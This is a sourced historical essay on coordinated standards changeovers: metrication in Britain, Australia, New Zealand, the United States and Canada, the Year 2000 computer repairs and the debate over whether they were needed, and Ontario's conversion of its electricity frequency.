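The Board had warned ministers in 1974 that, without legal cut-off dates, some retailers would refuse to change and would deter the rest. In 1976 Parliament gave the government power to set such dates. During 1977 the Board persuaded retailers and consumer organisations to agree on programmes that would make all sales of loose food and measured goods metric by the end of 1981. One of the main conditions was that the law should back the dates.

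Ministers laid the draft orders before Parliament in March 1978 and withdrew them in May. *Going metric* (Wheatcroft, 1978), a magazine article hostile to metrication, reported that the government's managers in both Houses were not confident of winning the vote. An election was also approaching. The government then asked the Board to find out whether retailers would voluntarily make the change they had just agreed to make by law.

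The Board consulted about a hundred organisations and reported in October 1979. No body representing retailers, wholesalers, packers or makers of measuring equipment would recommend a voluntary change in the near future. Their reason was the same as with carpets. Even if every member of a trade association switched, many shops outside it would go on selling in pounds and yards to win customers. Like the hockey players who would wear helmets if the league required it, all of the retail sectors said they would accept an early timetable if legislation guaranteed fair competition, although none was enthusiastic and some wanted an exemption for the smallest shops. Lord Jacques told the Lords the same on behalf of the co-operative shops, which handled 11 per cent of the retail food trade.

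Ministers had some reason to be nervous. In a survey of August 1979, 46 per cent of the people who knew about the change to metric opposed it and 31 per cent were in favour, though 84 per cent thought they would manage when they had to. The Conservative government elected that year announced in November that it planned no more compulsory orders. It closed the Metrication Board in April 1980 by letting the members' terms run out.

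Packaged food had gone much better in Britain over the same years. For food, ministers did use the law. They agreed a timetable with each group of manufacturers, then set dates after which nobody could pack or sell sugar, bread, butter, tea and other staples in the old sizes. By the start of 1980, over 95 per cent of basic packaged foods by value came in round metric sizes. In August 1979, when margarine, butter and instant coffee were all changing, the Metrication Board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, of which 38 were complaints about metrication.

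The comparison is imperfect because packaged food was an easier case. A few large manufacturers could change what shops sold across a whole country, and a shopper who picks up a packet of butter looks at the price of the packet. When ministers permitted but did not require metric packs of instant coffee, most of the trade adopted them, whereas the same permission for potatoes had little effect. Still, national character cannot explain why the British public calmly accepted kilograms on packets at a time when greengrocers would not risk putting them on price tickets.

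### All parties and sector committees in Australia

Australia decided to go metric five years after Britain did. A Senate committee with members from all parties held an inquiry and unanimously recommended the change. *Australian experience* (1981), an extract from the final report of the Metric Conversion Board, the Australian counterpart of Britain's board, lists the firm commitment of the federal and state governments first among the reasons for metrication's success, and the committee's recommendation second. Metrication stayed almost entirely out of party politics, and because all parties had backed the change, the Board could spend its time planning instead of defending the decision.

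The Parliament of Australia's *Metric Conversion Act 1970* (1970) also set the goal of progressively bringing metric units into use "as the sole system of measurement". Anyone deciding that year whether to buy imperial scales or machine tools knew that the government meant the old units to disappear. In its 1965 statement, Britain had said only that metric would become the primary system.

The Act did not set dates for each industry to convert. The Board left that to sector committees, whose members were national leaders nominated by the organisations concerned. Each committee drafted a programme by consensus, sent it for criticism to as many of the people affected as possible, then revised it and published it widely. The Board reported that its committees made thousands of decisions this way and that hardly any were later challenged. It found that other firms generally accepted a plan made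 by their industry's leaders, and it also recruited large organisations to convert first.

Standards bodies usually write the technical standards that engineers and builders work to after an industry has settled its practice. Australia converted many standards to metric before the industries changed over. The Board called this a most important element in many conversions, because manufacturers could then build to metric sizes before their customers asked for them.

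The Board set a separate "M-day" for many key changes, a common date for switching one activity to metric. On 1 September 1972 the Bureau of Meteorology stopped issuing temperatures in Fahrenheit. The change to the roads began on 1 July 1974. Crews had already put up covered metric signs beside the old ones, and during July they removed the old signs and uncovered the new. Practically every road sign in the country changed within a month, according to an official history by Kevin Wilks, quoted in *And now for something completely different*, a blog post by Sven, a metric campaigner.

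A transport committee had coordinated the work with traffic engineers, motoring associations and mapmakers (Australian Screen's *Metric Motoring*). The Department of Transport paid A$200,000 for a publicity campaign, and the Metric Conversion Board produced 2.5 million pamphlets, which drivers could pick up at post offices and police stations (Metric Views' *50 years of metric road signs in Australia*, 2024). Opponents had predicted slaughter on the roads from drivers who did not understand the new speeds, but Wilks reported that none occurred. Road signs are unusually well suited to changing on a common date because public authorities own all of them, in Britain as well as Australia, and no competitor can leave the old ones standing.

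Australia also deliberately kept dual running short. The Board thought that people learn a unit by having to use it, and that a reader who sees "20 °C (68 °F)" looks only at the familiar number. It therefore limited dual labels to cases where people needed to know the measurement, such as signs for bridge clearances and flood depths. The Bureau of Meteorology gave the same reason for dropping Fahrenheit at once, citing experience overseas. Neither body tested the idea experimentally, but it is consistent with what happened in Britain, where some shops had to price metric packs of food by the pound.

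### Shops in Australia and New Zealand

None of this was enough to get shops to convert. Voluntary retail programmes in three Australian states failed because customers were confused and the shops that converted lost trade to those that did not. The states then began to legislate, and by 1979 most states and territories had banned imperial units for weighing, measuring and pricing loose food and goods sold by length or area. The Metric Conversion Board claimed that orderly trading followed almost immediately.

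Australia's Board had the same motive to praise its own work as Britain's Decimal Currency Board did, but its account of the shops is more credible than most such claims because it includes the failure of the voluntary approach the Board had preferred. Britain's Metrication Board, an outside observer, gave the same account. White added a detail she had only just learned: the Australian plan let shopkeepers keep their old scales but banned the sale of new imperial ones, so the number of imperial scales in use fell as they wore out.

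New Zealand is a useful comparison because its metrication board began with no legislation behind it. Ian Stevenson, the board's chairman, described the programme in an article that Metric Commission Canada (1980) reprinted in its newsletter. Fourteen sector committees with more than 300 members planned the work, and the packaging timetable alone had 121 separately timed events. The target was 75 per cent conversion by the end of 1976. By then the country had passed 85 per cent, and only the planned timetables for bread and postal charges had not started.

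Supermarkets and large stores had gone metric, but a few sellers of meat, fish, vegetables and cloth, most of them small, still refused, and some gained an advantage by it. Some said they would change only when the law required it. This annoyed the retailers who had already changed, and their federations pressed the government to compel the rest.

The government took the necessary powers at the end of 1976, despite resistance from the opposition party. From late 1977, inspectors no longer certified imperial scales for use in trade. Metric prices became compulsory in 1978, though shops could also show the imperial price, less prominently, until 30 June 1979. Most shops dropped the imperial price before then. Stevenson reported that there had been no prosecutions.

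Both countries therefore converted most of their economies through voluntary planning and used compulsion only in trades where a few holdouts could spoil the change for everyone else. Wilks called the Australian change "largely voluntary", and industries did choose how and when to convert, but Parliament had already decided that they would.

Australia took longer to drop the last imperial units. According to an official chronology that Terry Simpson posted to a mailing list, property dealings went metric only in 1987, and the remaining imperial units stopped being legal for general use in 1988.

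### An American board without a decision

In 1971 a US government study recommended that the country go metric within ten years, and bills in Congress proposed the same. The Metric Conversion Act that Congress passed in December 1975 set up a US Metric Board to coordinate voluntary conversion, but it had no ten-year target and stated no preference for metric units. The Metric Maven's *The Metric Hearings of 1975*, another campaigner's blog post, quotes the House committee's view that "the marketplace—not the Congress or the Metric Board" should decide whether and when any sector converted.

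Many Americans thought the country had already decided to convert. For *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric System* (1978), GAO sent questionnaires to businesses and commissioned an opinion poll. It found that 42 per cent of small businesses, 30 per cent of building and construction associations and 23 per cent of the public believed conversion was compulsory. Fewer than 20 per cent knew what the policy was. GAO attributed the confusion partly to the name of the Act and the existence of a board.

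GAO also noticed that the confusion was affecting businesses. Most of those that replied thought conversion was inevitable for their industry, and this belief had done as much to start them converting as any benefit they expected. Each conversion then made the next one look more inevitable. Such expectations can carry a changeover through, but these rested on a mistake about the law, which GAO saw as its duty to correct. It advised Congress to decide openly which system should predominate, because keeping two for long would be inefficient and confusing.

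Congress did not decide whether the United States should convert to metric. The Metric Board was supposed to neither promote nor discourage conversion, according to testimony in GAO's *Oversight of the United States Metric Board* (1979). Its members came from different regions and industries and disagreed even about what Congress had meant by the Metric Conversion Act, according to Metric Commission Canada. The Reagan administration closed the Board in 1982.

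American firms that wanted to plan a change together also worried about antitrust law. In 1978 the soft drink makers' association asked the Justice Department whether it could legally draw up voluntary guidelines for metric bottles. The department replied that it could not judge without a more concrete proposal, and that the answer would depend on what the firms discussed and agreed. The Canadian newsletter reported that this did not encourage the group to go ahead. Australian committees were doing much the same planning at their government's invitation.

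Congress tried again in 1988. It named the metric system the preferred system for American trade and told federal agencies to use it in their business by the end of September 1992, where practical. GAO found that by 1994 more than 30 agencies had produced guidelines, plans or progress reports, but they struggled to buy metric goods. Federal orders made up too small a share of most markets to persuade suppliers to change. The armed forces and NASA asked for exemptions covering whole ships and satellites. The National Weather Service worked in metric units internally but converted its data to customary units for the public because broadcasters feared complaints.

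Federal construction was the exception, as public construction had been in Britain. The government spent about $40 billion a year on it and could set the terms. It also helped that about 95 per cent of the products in a building would stay the same size, so the conversion was mostly soft.

Canada pursued metrication with more resolve than the United States, but its Metric Commission recognised from the start that American progress would affect Canada's pace, because so much Canadian industry sold to American customers. Even so, the provinces converted their road signs, and by early 1980 about 85 per cent of petrol stations sold by the litre.

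Canada followed the British pattern in food shops. Grocers, scale makers and consumers' representatives spent five years on a plan that included compulsory dates, and the retail food industry unanimously asked for the regulations. A new minister then postponed them for at least a year. After a change of government in 1984, Canada closed the Commission and relaxed the retail rules. Canadian drivers still use kilometres, but food shops still commonly advertise prices by the pound.

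### The case for leaving people alone

Supporters of metrication tended to treat their opponents as sentimental, which was true of some. Lord Monson, who spoke against it in the Lords, said that traditional measures were part of the country's heritage and literature, but he also made practical arguments. He said that imperial units had grown out of everyday needs and so were easy to picture, and that a foot or a dozen divides neatly by three. Exporters already printed their instructions in several languages, so he thought they could surely print two sets of weights. Monson had no objection to metric units where they served a purpose, and was happy to see wine and spirits sold in litres, but he objected to forcing them on people who preferred other units.

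Wheatcroft made the sharper argument that industry needed metric sizes because its foreign customers wanted them, but a household in London did not therefore need to buy potatoes by the kilogram. He wrote that metric units make calculation easier, but that shoppers hardly ever do those calculations. The Metrication Board argued that shops had to change because engineering firms said their own progress depended on it, but it never showed how greengrocers' scales held those firms back.

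The costs were also uncertain. The Metrication Board admitted that no country had calculated them. In Britain the employers' federation offered a sample of five small companies, which expected to spend £320,000 on converting and to save £709,000 a year, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and chosen by a supporter of the change. Opponents in Australia put the national bill at A$2.5 billion. Wilks replied that even this came to A$179 a person, or A$18 a year over ten years. Sven adds that such figures probably included the cost of replacing equipment such as petrol pumps, which owners would soon have had to replace anyway.

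GAO thought that conversion would cost the United States billions of dollars and doubted most of the benefits. Of the largest American industrial companies that answered its questionnaire, 60 per cent believed that metric units would make trade easier, but more than 80 per cent expected no significant change in their own exports or imports. With its huge home market, the United States had less to gain than Britain or New Zealand. On this view, it was partly reasonable for the country to keep its customary units, although it never quite decided to do so.

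Shoppers suspected that firms would use the change to raise prices. In Britain, 65 per cent of those surveyed in 1979 thought that metrication put prices up unfairly, but two official investigations found no such effect on staple foods. American shoppers had better grounds for suspicion, as GAO found that most wines and spirits that had moved to metric bottles rose in price by up to 11 per cent more than those that had not, with the largest increases in the sizes hardest to compare.

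Viscount Trenchard, the industry minister who answered the Lords debate, defended the voluntary policy on different grounds. He wanted Britain to go metric and thought it nearly had. He argued that the remaining sectors faced different difficulties, such as machines that would need imperial spare parts for decades, so a single date would suit some and harm others. He noted that Australia had compelled its shops to change but had not taken its engineering as far as Britain had. The Metrication Board thought Australian engineering was close to the practical limit, given the need for spares, so the two accounts agree at least that law could not speed up the change in engineering very much.

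Trenchard had a weaker case on loose food. He expected the trade associations to arrange an orderly programme among themselves, although they had told the Board a few months earlier that they could not. When asked what the government would do if there was little progress in two or three years, he declined to answer because the question was hypothetical.

Monson's argument from freedom also has a problem. Lord Orr-Ewing, a former chairman of the Board, pointed out that shopkeepers had never been free to decide how much a pound weighed, because governments have long regulated weights and measures to prevent cheating. But those rules protect customers from shopkeepers, whereas banning accurate imperial weights mostly protects shopkeepers from one another, which is a weaker reason to threaten anyone with a fine. South Africa made the requirement to switch easier to accept by paying to convert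 shop scales and petrol pumps, which Britain did not do.

Wheatcroft agreed with the people he was attacking that, if Britain was going to change, comprehensive legislation at the start would have been simpler and more honest than years of coaxing and piecemeal orders. An order of 1994 eventually required shops to price carpet by the square metre, though they could show the imperial price beside it, no more prominently (minister's answer, Hansard 1997). Metric pricing and weighing of loose food became compulsory in 2000, nearly twenty years after the date that retailers had accepted in 1977. UKMA complains on its campaign page, *Fair measurement for retailers*, that some carpet sellers still advertise by the square yard, which makes the price look about 16 per cent lower.

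## The Year 2000 computer problem

During the 1990s, governments and companies worldwide repaired computer programs that could not tell the year 2000 from 1900. British ministers had dropped the dates for metric road signs and food shops when those dates became awkward, but nobody could drop this one because the calendar set it. Most of the large organisations that took the problem seriously finished in time, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Some writers on AI now treat the effort, known as Y2K, as a model, although people who lived through it still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

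### Two-digit years and how to repair them

Early programmers left the "19" off the year because punched cards held only 80 characters and computer memory was expensive. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, who reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and never expected them to last more than a few years. Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he saw the repairs firsthand but also has a reason to defend them.

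Leaving out the century does no harm until a program compares dates on either side of 2000. In the talk *Y2K*, software engineer Amir Safavi describes a program that runs a test whenever more than three days have passed since the last one. If it last ran the test on 28 December 1999, it should run it again on 1 January 2000, four days later. But the program reads "00" as 1900, calculates that −36,520 days have passed, and skips the test. It would keep skipping the test without showing an error message.

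The thorough repair was date expansion, which meant storing the year as four digits. This was difficult because programs pass dates to one another. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" first brought the problem wide attention, explained to Columbia Engineering that a bank might have more than 50,000 programs, and that the output of one is the input of the next. Changing the first program therefore meant changing the second, and so on until the bank reached a program that belonged to one of its suppliers.

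Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left years as two digits in the data and added a rule for working out the century. Safavi's example is a university founded in 1955. It has no graduates from before then, so its software can read 55 to 99 as 1955 to 1999, and 00 to 54 as 2000 to 2054. Suppose a student enrolled in 97 and graduated in 03. The old program would calculate the length of the course as 3 minus 97, or −94 years. With the window, it subtracts 1997 from 2003 and gets 6.

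The rule suits graduation dates but not the birthdays of older staff, since it would turn a lecturer born in 1952 into one born in 2052. Other programmers chose other windows. Thomas describes one that ran from 1920 to 2019:

| Stored year | Window 1955–2054 | Window 1920–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 03 | 2003 | 2003 |
| 20 | 2020 | 1920 |
| 54 | 2054 | 1954 |
| 55 | 1955 | 1955 |
| 97 | 1997 | 1997 |

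If two connected systems use different windows, they disagree about every two-digit year from 20 to 54. Each window also runs out. On 1 January 2055, the university's program will read the new year as 1955. Windowing therefore only postponed the problem. Thomas says nobody knows how many windowed systems are still running. But windowing let a firm do most of its repairs without waiting for everyone it exchanged data with, much as a converter does.

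Organisations had a settled standard to work to. In January 1997 the British Standards Institution published four rules. The current date must never interrupt a program, calculations must work the same way before and after 2000, the century must be clear in all stored data, and 2000 must count as a leap year. A program could either state the century or infer it by an unambiguous rule, so both methods of repair were allowed. Companies increasingly wrote the rules into contracts.

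### A deadline that nobody could move

The year 2000 was the kind of date that Ostrovsky and Schwarz recommend, because even a short delay would do damage. A firm that repaired its payroll software in February would already have failed to pay its staff in January. The firm would bear much of the damage itself, and a bank had nothing to gain by leaving its interest calculations broken, whereas a carpet shop could gain by keeping to square yards. Most of the work therefore did not pose a free-rider problem. It did need some coordination, since a firm with perfect software could still come to a halt if its suppliers or electricity company failed.

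But the date had little effect while it was far away. In 1978 de Jager warned his boss, who told him to relax because somebody would fix the problem by then. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls a British bank installing a new accounting package in 1986. Its computer security manager pointed out that the package used two-digit years and would begin to fail in 1999, starting with 180-day deposits. The board had already approved the package, senior managers refused to change it, and he resigned. The bank later spent a fortune on the repair. In May 1995, a survey of 535 British organisations found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15 per cent of senior managers were. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

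Early failures helped companies prepare. Programs that handled future dates began to fail in the mid-1990s, when companies first issued cards and policies that ran to 2000 or later. One insurer sent renewal notices for cover from 1996 to 1900. Such mistakes cost little to fix, and they gave technical staff evidence of the problem to show their directors. Most companies then set an internal deadline of December 1998, to leave a year for testing and delays.

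### Auditors, banks and customers

Auditors influenced directors more directly. Before signing a company's accounts, an auditor has to judge whether the company can stay in business. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients saying that all critical systems and equipment would need certificates showing they would work through 2000. A company without those certificates risked not having its accounts approved. According to Thomas, companies responded by rushing to get assurances from suppliers and to replace anything the suppliers would not vouch for.

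Asking for a certificate for every piece of equipment also caused waste. An auditor who does this cannot tell a dangerous machine from a harmless one, and suppliers saw a chance to sell upgrades. Thomas says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock.

Visa, then a consortium of 20,000 banks, planned to fine those that were not ready for 2000. About 10 per cent of its card terminals rejected cards that expired in that year, so it first asked the banks to stop issuing such cards. In January 1997 the press reported that the fines would start in April and recur every month until a bank's systems worked. Thomas's lecture gives the top fine as £10,000 a month in one place and £100,000 in another. Fines made sense because a faulty terminal also turned away other banks' customers, so the bank that owned it did not bear all the harm.

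Large manufacturers put similar demands on their suppliers. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to house the consultants it needed for General Motors' work in Europe alone. Smaller customers had less influence. Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist who sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, found that suppliers answered the university's enquiries with letters "crafted by lawyers to give no bankable assurance at all".

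In the United States, securities law added to the pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, told them that Y2K fell under the usual rules on disclosing risks to investors. A 1999 report by the U.S. Senate called this a blunt tool. The disclosures of March 1998 had been disappointing, and some companies had left Y2K out on the grounds that it posed no material threat to them. The Commission then clarified the law and took action against stockbroking firms that failed to report on their readiness (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000).

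### Legal protection for sharing test results

Thousands of organisations owned the same equipment, so one hospital's test of a heart monitor could have spared every other hospital with that model from repeating it. But industry representatives told the U.S. Senate that companies feared customers would sue them if a statement about readiness turned out to be wrong. Companies also worried that working with competitors would break antitrust law. American soft drink makers had the same worry when they wanted to plan metric bottles together.

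In October 1998 Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) to ease companies' fears that sharing Y2K information would expose them to lawsuits or antitrust claims. FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Information & Readiness Disclosure Act* summarises its terms. Nobody could use a company's formal readiness disclosure against it in court to prove that its statements about Y2K were true. The protection did not cover fraud, bad faith or some contract claims. A narrow antitrust exemption let competitors exchange information until July 2001.

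GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that, after the Act passed, several large telephone companies offered their information to smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences where local companies could hear about the faults and fixes others had found. These examples come from the White House council that coordinated the American effort, so they are not independent evidence. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the Act from that of the approaching date, which was only fourteen months away when the Act passed.

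A shared record of which medical devices were ready for 2000 could save hospitals a lot of duplicated work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a public clearing house for this information, and it received about 317,000 enquiries in a year and a half. The FDA's British counterpart declined to set one up, arguing in 1997 that passing on unverified claims would be irresponsible, so hundreds of British hospitals wrote separately to the same manufacturers.

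### Coordinators with little power

President Clinton created the White House council in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to run it. Koskinen wrote in *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020) that he might have been the only person willing to take the job. He had real authority behind him within the government. The President had told agency heads to give the work the highest priority, and a House subcommittee graded each agency on a report card. In May 1997 the agencies reported that 21 per cent of their critical systems were ready, and by December 1999 the figure was 99.9 per cent.

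Koskinen could not give orders to private companies. His council set up more than 25 working groups, each led by a federal agency and joined by trade associations that surveyed their members and published the results. The Senate committee thought there was no time for regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators. It noticed that banks were assessing telephone companies, which were assessing power companies, and that published progress reports made firms anxious not to finish last.

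In 1996 Britain set up a public-private body called Taskforce 2000. The Labour government elected the next year added its own agency, Action 2000, whose budget rose from £1 million to £17 million. It also set aside another £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms. Anderson was unimpressed because responsibility had passed from one minister to another and he had heard that the Treasury did not believe in the problem.

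International coordination started very late. In December 1998 the United Nations invited national coordinators to a meeting, and about 120 countries sent delegates. Koskinen estimated that half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. Two months later the World Bank paid for a small International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had no power over anyone. It sent bulletins about every ten days, organised conferences and published what each country said about its own readiness. By June 1999 more than 170 countries were sending delegates, and Koskinen judged that nearly all had begun serious work.

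### What the tests found

The most convincing way to test a system for failures was to set its clock forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. When the date changed to 2000, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also stopped working, so the company could not have paid its workers. A year later, the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. They expected nothing to happen, but the computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. The Swedish case is less certain than Chrysler's, because Thomas takes it from a website, while Chrysler's chairman described his company's test himself.

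Other tests found fewer problems. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. About 83 used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or three or four controllers, would have failed. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of chips embedded in equipment to fail. A year later, according to the Senate committee, tests pointed to 0.001 per cent, which made the earlier forecast at least 2,000 times too high.

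### What failed in January 2000

There were many failures, but most were small. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that its computer listed as a hundred years overdue. About 900 families in a South Korean apartment complex lost their heating. Wind-shear alarms failed at eight American sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. The Pentagon could not process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems normally until 3 January. American doctors and hospitals sent in more than 50,000 insurance claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly because they had not upgraded their software.

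The published lists are not entirely reliable. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, citing a news page that no longer exists. The only nuclear plant incidents on the Senate committee's list are minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants in the United States and problems with non-critical computers at two in Spain. The committee could not check every incident on its list.

One failure did serious harm. Nine hospitals in England used a laboratory program that had worked perfectly for ten years. From January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which affect the risk that a baby will have Down's syndrome, and more than 150 women received wrong results. Some women who should have had further tests were told they did not need them. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

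### What it cost

Nobody knows the total cost. The Senate committee collected several estimates for the United States. The lowest, from the Commerce Department, was about $100 billion, and the highest, from Gartner, a consultancy that advised on Y2K, was $150 billion to $225 billion. The research firm IDC estimated the worldwide cost at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated it at $500 billion. The only fairly firm figure is the $8.34 billion that the US government's budget office recorded for federal agencies.

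Estimators had no agreed method for calculating the cost, and many companies used the occasion to replace old systems that were due for replacement anyway. Thomas, who had every reason to stress the size of the effort, says that the usual estimate of $300 billion to $500 billion is not well supported by evidence.

The cost of repairing each line of code fell quickly. In 1996 the usual estimate was $1 to $2 a line for business programs, and experts expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, according to the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), new software tools could find and correct the dates automatically, and the price fell to a few cents. The US Social Security Administration alone had over 50 million lines to check. This would have cost $50 million to $100 million at the 1996 price, but only $1.5 million at three cents a line.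 Thomas gives the same figures in almost the same words, so the two count as a single source.

The first organisations to start therefore paid higher prices than those that followed, and helped fund the tools that later made the work cheap. They went ahead because they depended most on their computers and could not risk waiting.

### Whether the effort was needed

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had said much the same in newspaper articles before 2000, so this was not hindsight. He accepted that a few critical systems needed repair in advance. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break, as people do with other software faults.

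Quiggin's main evidence came from countries and organisations that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Small firms and schools in many countries did nothing. Hardly anything went wrong in these places, although British and American officials had warned of trouble and some had advised against travelling to Italy.

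He also thought the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner had forecast that 35 per cent of all failures would happen during 1999, which implied only about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

Thomas replies that the latecomers benefited from other people's work. A small firm in Naples ran much the same commercial software as one in London, and by 1999 the makers had corrected it for everybody. Latecomers with their own programs could use the cheap new tools. Koskinen gave a similar explanation for developing countries in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs (2000), adding that they relied less on computers. Thomas also concedes to the sceptics that consultants and suppliers exaggerated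 the threat, and that systems depended on one another less tightly than experts had feared.

Quiggin had anticipated this reply. He argued that if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices, each needing its own check, then one country's checking could hardly have protected another. And if latecomers could rely on American efforts, Australia should have done the same. The first point holds for embedded chips but is weaker for commercial software, where one correction serves every copy. The second is fair advice for one medium-sized country but not for every country, because if all had waited, there would have been no corrected products or cheap tools to use.

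Italy also did more than Quiggin acknowledged. The Cooperation Center, using IDC's data, put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion. That was about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how much technology a country had. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because American companies had started years earlier.

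Anderson's study of Cambridge University is the best evidence from the time. He finished it three weeks before the date, before the outcome was known. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which between them ran hospital clinics, laboratories, kitchens and aircraft. Each listed its systems and tested them or asked the supplier. Most of the faulty systems only needed their date reset by hand. A few had to be scrapped, including some electronic door locks, which metal locks could have replaced. He concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's operations if everyone had ignored them until January, and that small businesses which did nothing were acting rationally.

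The same survey also supports Thomas. Some equipment would have failed without new software, including all the major capital equipment with a Y2K fault, such as magnetic resonance scanners. The manufacturers sent the corrections in time, and Anderson thought their customers would surely have sued them otherwise. The university could take a relaxed approach partly because its suppliers had done this work.

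Settling the dispute would require comparing similar systems that differed only in whether anybody had corrected them. The most useful cases would be programs that organisations had written for themselves, since no outside supplier could have repaired those. An Italian bank that left such a program alone and had no trouble would support Quiggin, while one that repaired it in a hurry in late 1999 with American tools would support Thomas. Researchers could also have collected the faults that organisations found before 2000 and asked what each would have cost if left alone, as Anderson did for one university.

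Hardly anyone gathered such evidence. Companies had no reason to publish their faults, and 32 countries, including Britain, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center although journalists had found some there. Surveys before 1 January 2000 showed that over 70 per cent of American companies had already had Y2K faults that the public never heard about. This suggests that the problem was common and that firms could usually fix the faults after they occurred.

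The available evidence favours Thomas on large financial systems and Quiggin on most embedded chips and small firms. Fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure, as the English hospitals show. A wrong risk figure is harder to notice than a locked door because it looks like any other number.

Quiggin persuasively explained the overspending by looking at managers' incentives. A manager who recommended a full repair could not lose, because the repair would get the credit if nothing went wrong. A manager who recommended waiting would at best save some money and at worst face a lawsuit, with a jury that had heard of the problem. So the legal and audit pressures that got large organisations to act also led them to check things that did not matter, and one Cambridge department asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

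After the date, the same lack of failures led many people to the opposite mistake of deciding that Y2K had been a trick. New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or had never been necessary. The environmental researcher Aidan Davison told Slate that people who succeed in avoiding a problem "don't have the evidence" that they succeeded. In a blog post 25 years later, also called *Y2K*, Quiggin observed that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind.

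## Electricity frequency in Ontario and Japan

In the Year 2000 repairs, every organisation had to find and fix its own programs. When Ontario changed the frequency of its electricity supply between 1949 and 1959, one public utility made the decision, paid for the work and sent crews to customers' homes to do it. Japan has had two frequencies since the 1890s, and in 2012 its government concluded that unifying them was unrealistic.

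### Clocks, motors and generators

The frequency of a mains supply is the number of times per second that its current completes a back-and-forth cycle, measured in hertz. Neidhöfer (2011), in *50-Hz frequency*, explains that a generator's frequency equals its number of pairs of magnetic poles times its speed. The generators that began work at Niagara Falls in 1895 had six pairs and turned 250 times a minute, producing 1,500 cycles a minute, or 25 a second. To produce 60 cycles a second at that speed, they would have needed 14.4 pairs, which is impossible.

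The frequency of the supply limits how fast an AC motor can turn. A motor with one pair of poles turns at up to 1,500 revolutions a minute on 25 cycles a second and up to 3,600 on 60. Electric clocks of the period kept time by counting cycles, so a 25-cycle clock on a 60-cycle supply advanced 24 hours in ten. A transformer built for 60 cycles can overheat on 25 because its iron core is too small. Ordinary light bulbs work on either frequency, although they flicker at 25. Two generators running at different frequencies cannot supply the same network unless a converter connects them.

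In the 1890s no single frequency suited every use. Low frequencies were better for large motors and long transmission lines, and high ones for lamps and transformers. At Niagara the turbine speed was already fixed, which helped settle the choice of 25 Hz. Many North American utilities then used 25 Hz for heavy power and 60 Hz for general supply, until 60 Hz gradually became the standard.

### Ontario's crews

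By the late 1940s, some 12,000 square miles of southern Ontario formed what the province's utility, the Hydro-Electric Power Commission (known as Hydro), called a "25-cycle island". Robert Saunders, a former mayor of Toronto and Hydro's chairman from 1948, pushed the conversion through, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Ontario Hydro*.

Hydro was short of power at the time. A drought had cut its output in the autumn of 1948, and *Your Hydro Chairman Reports* (Saunders, 1949) forecast that demand would grow by about 100,000 kilowatts a year. Hydro was building large new 60-cycle power stations and had already opened a station near London, Ontario, to convert between frequencies. If its customers had stayed on 25 cycles, it might have needed up to 100,000 kilowatts of extra converting equipment every year.

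The work went district by district. The Oakville-Trafalgar Journal's *Unique Power Change Over to Cut in District Consumers* (1951) describes an unusually easy case, in which 3,051 customers west of Toronto moved to 60 cycles from 66⅔, a frequency left over from a power station built in 1898. Crews first listed the equipment that would need adjusting, such as oil burners, record players, stove timers and clocks. A mobile depot spent three days in each area adjusting small clocks or exchanging them for new ones. On the afternoon of Sunday 27 May 1951, Hydro turned the power off for about two hours and restored it at 60 cycles. Nearby customers on 25 cycles had to wait, and those in Hamilton were not due to begin until 1954.

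Homes on 25 cycles needed more work. In January and February 1954, crews visited every house in Waterloo to convert the appliances, according to Waterloo Public Library. At a depot in neighbouring Kitchener, people could exchange clocks and fans that the crews could not convert.

Hydro did not need a common date for the whole province, because a washing machine only has to match its local supply. It could convert one district at a time, moving the same crews from each to the next. Households did not have to guess what their neighbours would do. They could not keep the old standard once the supply had changed, and they had little reason to resist because somebody else was paying for the new motors.

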